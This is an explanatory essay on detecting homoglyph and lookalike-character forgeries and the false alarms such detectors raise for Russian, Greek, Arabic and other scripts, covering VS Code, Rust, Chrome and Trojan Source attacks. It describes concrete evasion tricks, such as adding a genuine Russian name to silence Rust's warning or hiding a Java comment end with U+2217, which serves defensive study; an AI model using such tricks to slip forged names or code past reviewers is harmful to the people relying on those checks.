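The overall false positive rate is still 1 percent. The detector is tolerable for most users, but Russian and Greek readers get a warning for nearly one genuine name in five. They will probably switch the detector off, and then it won't catch their five impostors.

A developer who tests the detector on mostly English names will miss false alarms on names in other scripts, so the test has to measure the false-alarm rate for each script separately. If a detector raises no false alarms on a random sample of n genuine names, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate for Russian names is below 0.01 percent, a developer needs about 30,000 Russian names with no false alarms, and the same test for Greek needs another 30,000 Greek names.

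### Which languages have the most lookalikes

There is some evidence that readers of Cyrillic and Greek would get more of the false alarms. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied watermarks that a program hides in finished text by swapping characters for homoglyphs according to a secret key. Text can carry more hidden information in a language whose characters have more lookalikes. The study compared 40 language varieties using translations of the same sentences.

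They did not count how many letters each language could replace. They measured capacity in bits per character, averaged over ordinary text:

capacity = Σ p(c) × log₂ k(c)

p(c) is how often the character c occurs, and k(c) is the number of interchangeable forms it has, including itself. A character with no lookalike carries no bits, and one with four forms carries two.

| Language | Capacity from substitutions, in bits per character |
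|---|---|
| English | 4.78 |
| Greek | 4.07 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 3.94 |
| Russian | 3.79 |
| Armenian | 2.23 |
| Hindi | 1.47 |
| Japanese | 0.67 |
| Khmer | 0.57 |

These totals include alternative spaces, fullwidth letters and mathematical letters. For letters with a lookalike in another script, the researchers report 1.99 bits for English and 2.12 for Russian. English and Russian text therefore contain similar proportions of such letters. Russian text triggers the false alarms because most detectors treat ASCII letters as normal and flag the characters that resemble them.

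The low figures for Japanese and Khmer suggest that a detector of single characters would rarely flag ordinary text in those languages. But Nemecek and colleagues note that the Unicode Consortium's lookalike data are sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indian scripts. The data may omit some lookalikes in these scripts, and a detector that relies on the data would miss them.

### Visual Studio Code's boxes

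*Trojan Source*, a 2021 paper by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson at the University of Cambridge, described ways to hide malicious logic in source code. The best known uses invisible characters that control text direction. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) explains that these characters can reorder parts of a file on screen, so a reviewer reads something different from what the computer runs.

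Homoglyphs can have a similar effect. Leroy and Davis (2024), in *Unicode Source Code Handling*, give a short program that seems to fill a whole table with zeros, using one loop for the rows and another for the columns. Both loops appear to count with the letter i, but the inner counter is a Cyrillic і (U+0456). The line that writes the zeros uses the Latin i (U+0069), so the program clears only the diagonal.

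Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, responded by drawing boxes around uncommon invisible characters and any character that could pass for an ASCII one, according to its *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021). Users could exempt particular characters and choose whether the check covered comments. The check skipped Markdown, a documentation format, by default. In folders the user had not marked as trusted, the editor highlighted every non-ASCII character.

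Two later releases included changes meant to reduce the false positives. Visual Studio Code's *January 2022 (version 1.64)* (2022) added a list of exempt languages, which by default includes the editor's display language and the computer's own. It also let users turn off the check inside strings, the pieces of text that a program displays or processes.

Visual Studio Code's *February 2022 (version 1.65)* (2022) stopped the editor from highlighting a lookalike in a word of non-ASCII characters if at least one of them does not look like an ASCII character. The table applies these rules to four pieces of text in a trusted folder.

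| Text | November 2021 | February 2022, English-language computer | February 2022, Russian-language computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pаypal" with U+0430 | Box around а | Box around а | No box |
| журнал ("log") | Boxes around у (U+0443), р (U+0440) and а (U+0430) | No boxes | No boxes |
| сор ("litter"; U+0441, U+043E, U+0440) | Three boxes | Three boxes | No boxes |
| The Arabic letter ا (U+0627) by itself | Box | Box | Box |

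The February rule works well for журнал, because ж (U+0436) makes it obvious that the word is Cyrillic. The January rule is riskier. On a Russian computer, it removes the warning boxes from Russian words but also from the Cyrillic а (U+0430) in "pаypal", so a Russian programmer gets no warning about that forgery.

Complaints continued after these changes. In *Fix issue With VS Code*, a user asks why the editor puts a box around ا (U+0627), an upright stroke that resembles a Latin l (U+006C). According to the answer, the editor may now leave a series of Arabic letters unmarked. In *Why some characters are marked out?*, a user of Cursor, which is based on Visual Studio Code, asks about marked letters in a game's translation file. The advice was to turn off the check for lookalikes.

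Halonen (2024), in *VSCode unicode characters highlight box*, gave the same advice to users of Lean, a proof-checking language, because the editor was highlighting common mathematical symbols. Another forum member called the boxes "pretty harmful to Lean use", though a few posts don't show how many people were annoyed. Anyone who followed the advice also lost the box around the Cyrillic а (U+0430) in "pаypal".

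Leroy and Davis advise against highlighting single characters that resemble ASCII, because of "unacceptable false positive rates" in other scripts. They add that the people who have to switch such a check off are also the most likely to type a lookalike by accident. Their example is a Russian programmer naming something HTTPОтвет ("HTTP response"). The programmer types "HTTPOtwe" on a Latin keyboard, notices the mistake, deletes "twe" and continues in Cyrillic, which leaves a Latin O (U+004F) in place of the Cyrillic one (U+041E). When the programmer later types the name correctly, the compiler reports that no such name exists, and nothing on the screen explains why.

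### Rust's two checks

The Rust programming language's compiler compares names and scripts instead of marking single characters. Programmers can name variables and functions in many scripts, and *non_ascii_idents.rs*, a file in the compiler's source code, contains two warnings about lookalikes. Both are on by default and examine one crate (a program or library compiled as a unit) at a time.

The first warning, `confusable_idents`, appears when two different names in a crate have the same skeleton. The compiler also uses skeletons to check whether a name looks too much like a Rust keyword. It does not warn about two names that are both ASCII, so variables called l (U+006C) and I (U+0049) do not trigger a warning.

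The second, `mixed_script_confusables`, looks for a script that appears only through lookalike letters.

1. The compiler ignores ASCII characters and treats Latin as a script the programmer meant to use.
2. It groups the other letters in the crate's names by script.
3. It marks a script as suspicious if all its letters so far could pass for letters from another script. One letter that could not is enough to mark the script as verified.
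4. At the end, it warns about any script that is still suspicious and doesn't belong to the same writing system as a verified one.

In Rust's own test of this warning, the name роре (U+0440, U+043E, U+0440, U+0435) triggers it because all its letters have Latin lookalikes. Adding a real Russian word changes the result:

```rust
let роре = 1;    // U+0440, U+043E, U+0440, U+0435
let журнал = 2;  // begins with U+0436
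```

If the program contains only the first line, the compiler warns about Cyrillic. The second line adds ж (U+0436), which cannot be mistaken for a Latin letter, so the compiler marks the script as verified. This also removes the warning for роре, because the compiler checks the script across the whole crate. Almost any program with a few real Russian words avoids the warning for the same reason.

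A similar rule applies to Japanese. The katakana エ (U+30A8) resembles the Chinese character 工 (U+5DE5), so a crate gets a warning if エ is its only katakana letter, but not if it also contains the name カタカナ.

The two checks partly cover for each other.

| Names in the crate | Same-skeleton warning | Lookalike-script warning |
|---|---|---|
| роре (U+0440, U+043E, U+0440, U+0435) | No | Yes |
| роре and журнал | No | No |
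| роре and the Latin "pope" | Yes | Yes |
| роре, журнал and the Latin "pope" | Yes | No |
| сор (U+0441, U+043E, U+0440), meaning "litter" | No | Yes, a false positive |

A forger can silence the second warning by adding one ordinary Russian name. The first warning still works as long as the genuine name also appears in the crate, but Leroy and Davis give an example in C of how it may be absent. Somebody defines two functions that imitate the standard functions isspace and exp but have wholly Cyrillic names, іѕѕрасе (U+0456, U+0455, U+0455, U+0440, U+0430, U+0441, U+0435) and ехр (U+0435, U+0445, U+0440).

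Comparing all the names in the program's files catches the false isspace, because the program also uses the real one. It misses the false exp because the real one appears only in an outside library. A check that tracked which library names were available would find both. It would also avoid alarms about lookalike variables in unrelated parts of a program, but it is harder to build.

### Accented brand names

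Chrome's comparison with popular sites can affect companies that want to use the correct spelling of their names. To find such companies, Le Pochat, Van Goethem and Joosen visited a million popular domains for *Funny Accents* (2019) and compared each domain name with the site's page title. The title at nestle.com, for example, contained "Nestlé", which suggested that the company might want the same domain name with é (U+00E9).

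This gave them 15,276 accented names, of which 3,189 were registered. At least half of the registered names belonged to the owner of the plain version, and about 35 percent belonged to somebody else, usually a speculator. The researchers observed no malicious activity but warn that the blacklists they used miss many phishing sites.

Chrome's rule displayed 125 of the 15,276 names in Punycode. People had registered 74 of these, and 21 of those had the same owner as the popular site. Those 21 are false positives, because the rule stopped a company from showing its own name correctly. The other 53 belonged to someone else or to an owner the researchers could not identify, so the rule may have been useful there.

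The 21 names are about 1.3 percent of the 1,595 that the researchers matched to the original owner. Most of these owners used the accented name just to redirect visitors to the plain one, so visitors would see the Punycode only briefly. Two of the affected names did not redirect and already appeared as Punycode. Some owners may have chosen to redirect because browsers displayed accented names badly, but the study cannot show how many.

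Registries' rules on permitted characters had a larger effect, preventing anyone from registering 1,363 of the accented names. Škoda had trouble getting its name under many domain endings because few registries accepted Š (U+0160). Domain owners also caused false alarms. Among the accented domains that shared an owner with the original, 60.2 percent lacked a working secure connection even though the original site had one, so many visitors would have seen a certificate warning on a genuine site.

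The study covers only names in Latin letters. The researchers left out names in other scripts because there are several ways to convert them to Latin letters. Яндекс, for example, can become Iandeks, Jandeks or Yandeks. The results therefore don't show how often Chrome's rules affect a Russian or Greek business with a .com domain.

### Checking identifiers and leaving prose alone

A detector can avoid many false positives by checking only addresses, package names and account names, because ordinary prose contains foreign words, mathematical symbols and unusual spaces for many harmless reasons. Nemecek and colleagues describe how, in April 2025, an education company reported that two OpenAI models were leaving narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in long answers. People took the spaces for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

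This method misses changes to the prose, such as the altered "not" in paultendo's contract. It also needs a sensible definition of prose. Documentation is mostly prose, but it often contains installation commands that a coding agent may copy. Web addresses in source code are usually inside strings, so a programmer who turns off Visual Studio Code's check for strings may miss a false link.

Leroy and Davis show a Java comment that appears to end, with the usual asterisk and slash, before a safety check. The asterisk is actually the mathematical symbol ∗ (U+2217), so the comment continues and the safety check never runs. They recommend searching comments for lookalikes of the closing mark, but not searching strings for lookalikes of quotation marks, because curly quotation marks are common in strings and would cause too many false positives.

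### Comparing with names already known

Chrome's comparison with popular sites and Rust's comparison of names both raise an alarm only when one name resembles another. A Russian word that resembles none of the names it is compared with passes, even if all its letters have Latin lookalikes. A false alarm occurs only when two genuine names happen to look alike, as сор (U+0441, U+043E, U+0440) and "cop" do.

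Leroy and Davis suggest reducing false alarms further in an editor that can detect which font it is using. Programming fonts often draw I (U+0049) and l (U+006C) differently, and the editor could then ignore that pair. The choice of font makes a large difference. Nemecek and colleagues compared letters that have the same name and case in two of the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic alphabets, and found that the share of identical pairs ranged from 19 to 52 percent across the three fonts that contained all the letters. But a warning adjusted to one programmer's font may not protect a reviewer who reads the code in another.

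Comparing names against a list of known names cannot catch imitations of names missing from the list, such as the name of a small bank or an unused library function. It can also miss a near copy whose skeleton differs from the original's, as Chrome did with "аррӏө" (U+0430, U+0440, U+0440, U+04CF, U+04E9).

### Using the surrounding language

The other letters in a name can show whether a lookalike belongs there. Leroy and Davis propose splitting programming names at underscores, hyphens and changes between capital and lowercase letters. HTTPЗапрос ("HTTP request") becomes HTTP and Запрос, each in one script. A program should warn about a part only if the part mixes scripts more than the Unicode standard's "Highly Restrictive" level allows and would look the same written entirely in one of those scripts.

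| Name | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Строкa ("string"), ending in Latin a (U+0061) | Warning | It looks the same with Cyrillic а (U+0430) |
| Δt, with Greek Δ (U+0394) | No warning | Neither letter has a lookalike in the other's script |
| "pаypal" with U+0430 | Warning | It looks the same in Latin |
| "Toys-Я-Us" with Я (U+042F) | No warning | Я is a separate part |

Chrome instead uses the domain's ending as context, and Visual Studio Code uses the computer's language. None of these methods reliably catches a forgery written wholly in one script. The false "exp" passes the test for parts that mix scripts because all three letters are Cyrillic. Exempting Cyrillic endings or Russian-language computers also helps a forger who targets Russians.

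A forger can sometimes create the right context too, as the word журнал does in Rust. Visual Studio Code's February rule has a similar weakness. If the editor doesn't count ө (U+04E9) as an ASCII lookalike, that letter would remove the boxes from the rest of the false "apple".

### Warning before blocking

In its 2021 warning about text direction, GitHub tells users to ignore the warning if the characters are intentional. Wrongly blocking the text could prevent an Arabic or Hebrew speaker from publishing their work, whereas a false warning only distracts them for a moment.

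Rust's *non-ascii-idents*, the proposal behind the comparison of names, makes it a warning partly so that later versions of the compiler can still accept existing programs. The lookalike data change over time, so a project that turns the warnings into errors may find that its code no longer compiles after an update. Projects that want a stricter rule can switch on a separate check that rejects all non-ASCII names, much as curl's check rejects most non-ASCII characters.

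A warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and that takes time. If a person took 30 seconds to handle each alarm in the invented example, finding the 99 impostors would take about 84 hours. An agent that checks only whether a program compiled may never read the warning.

Developers can first log what a new rule would flag without showing any warnings. They can then count the false positives for each script and correct the rule before it interrupts users. Blocking makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as running an unknown package. Even then, the software should let the user approve a genuine name once, so that a Mongolian hotel or a Russian library doesn't trigger the same alarm on every visit.
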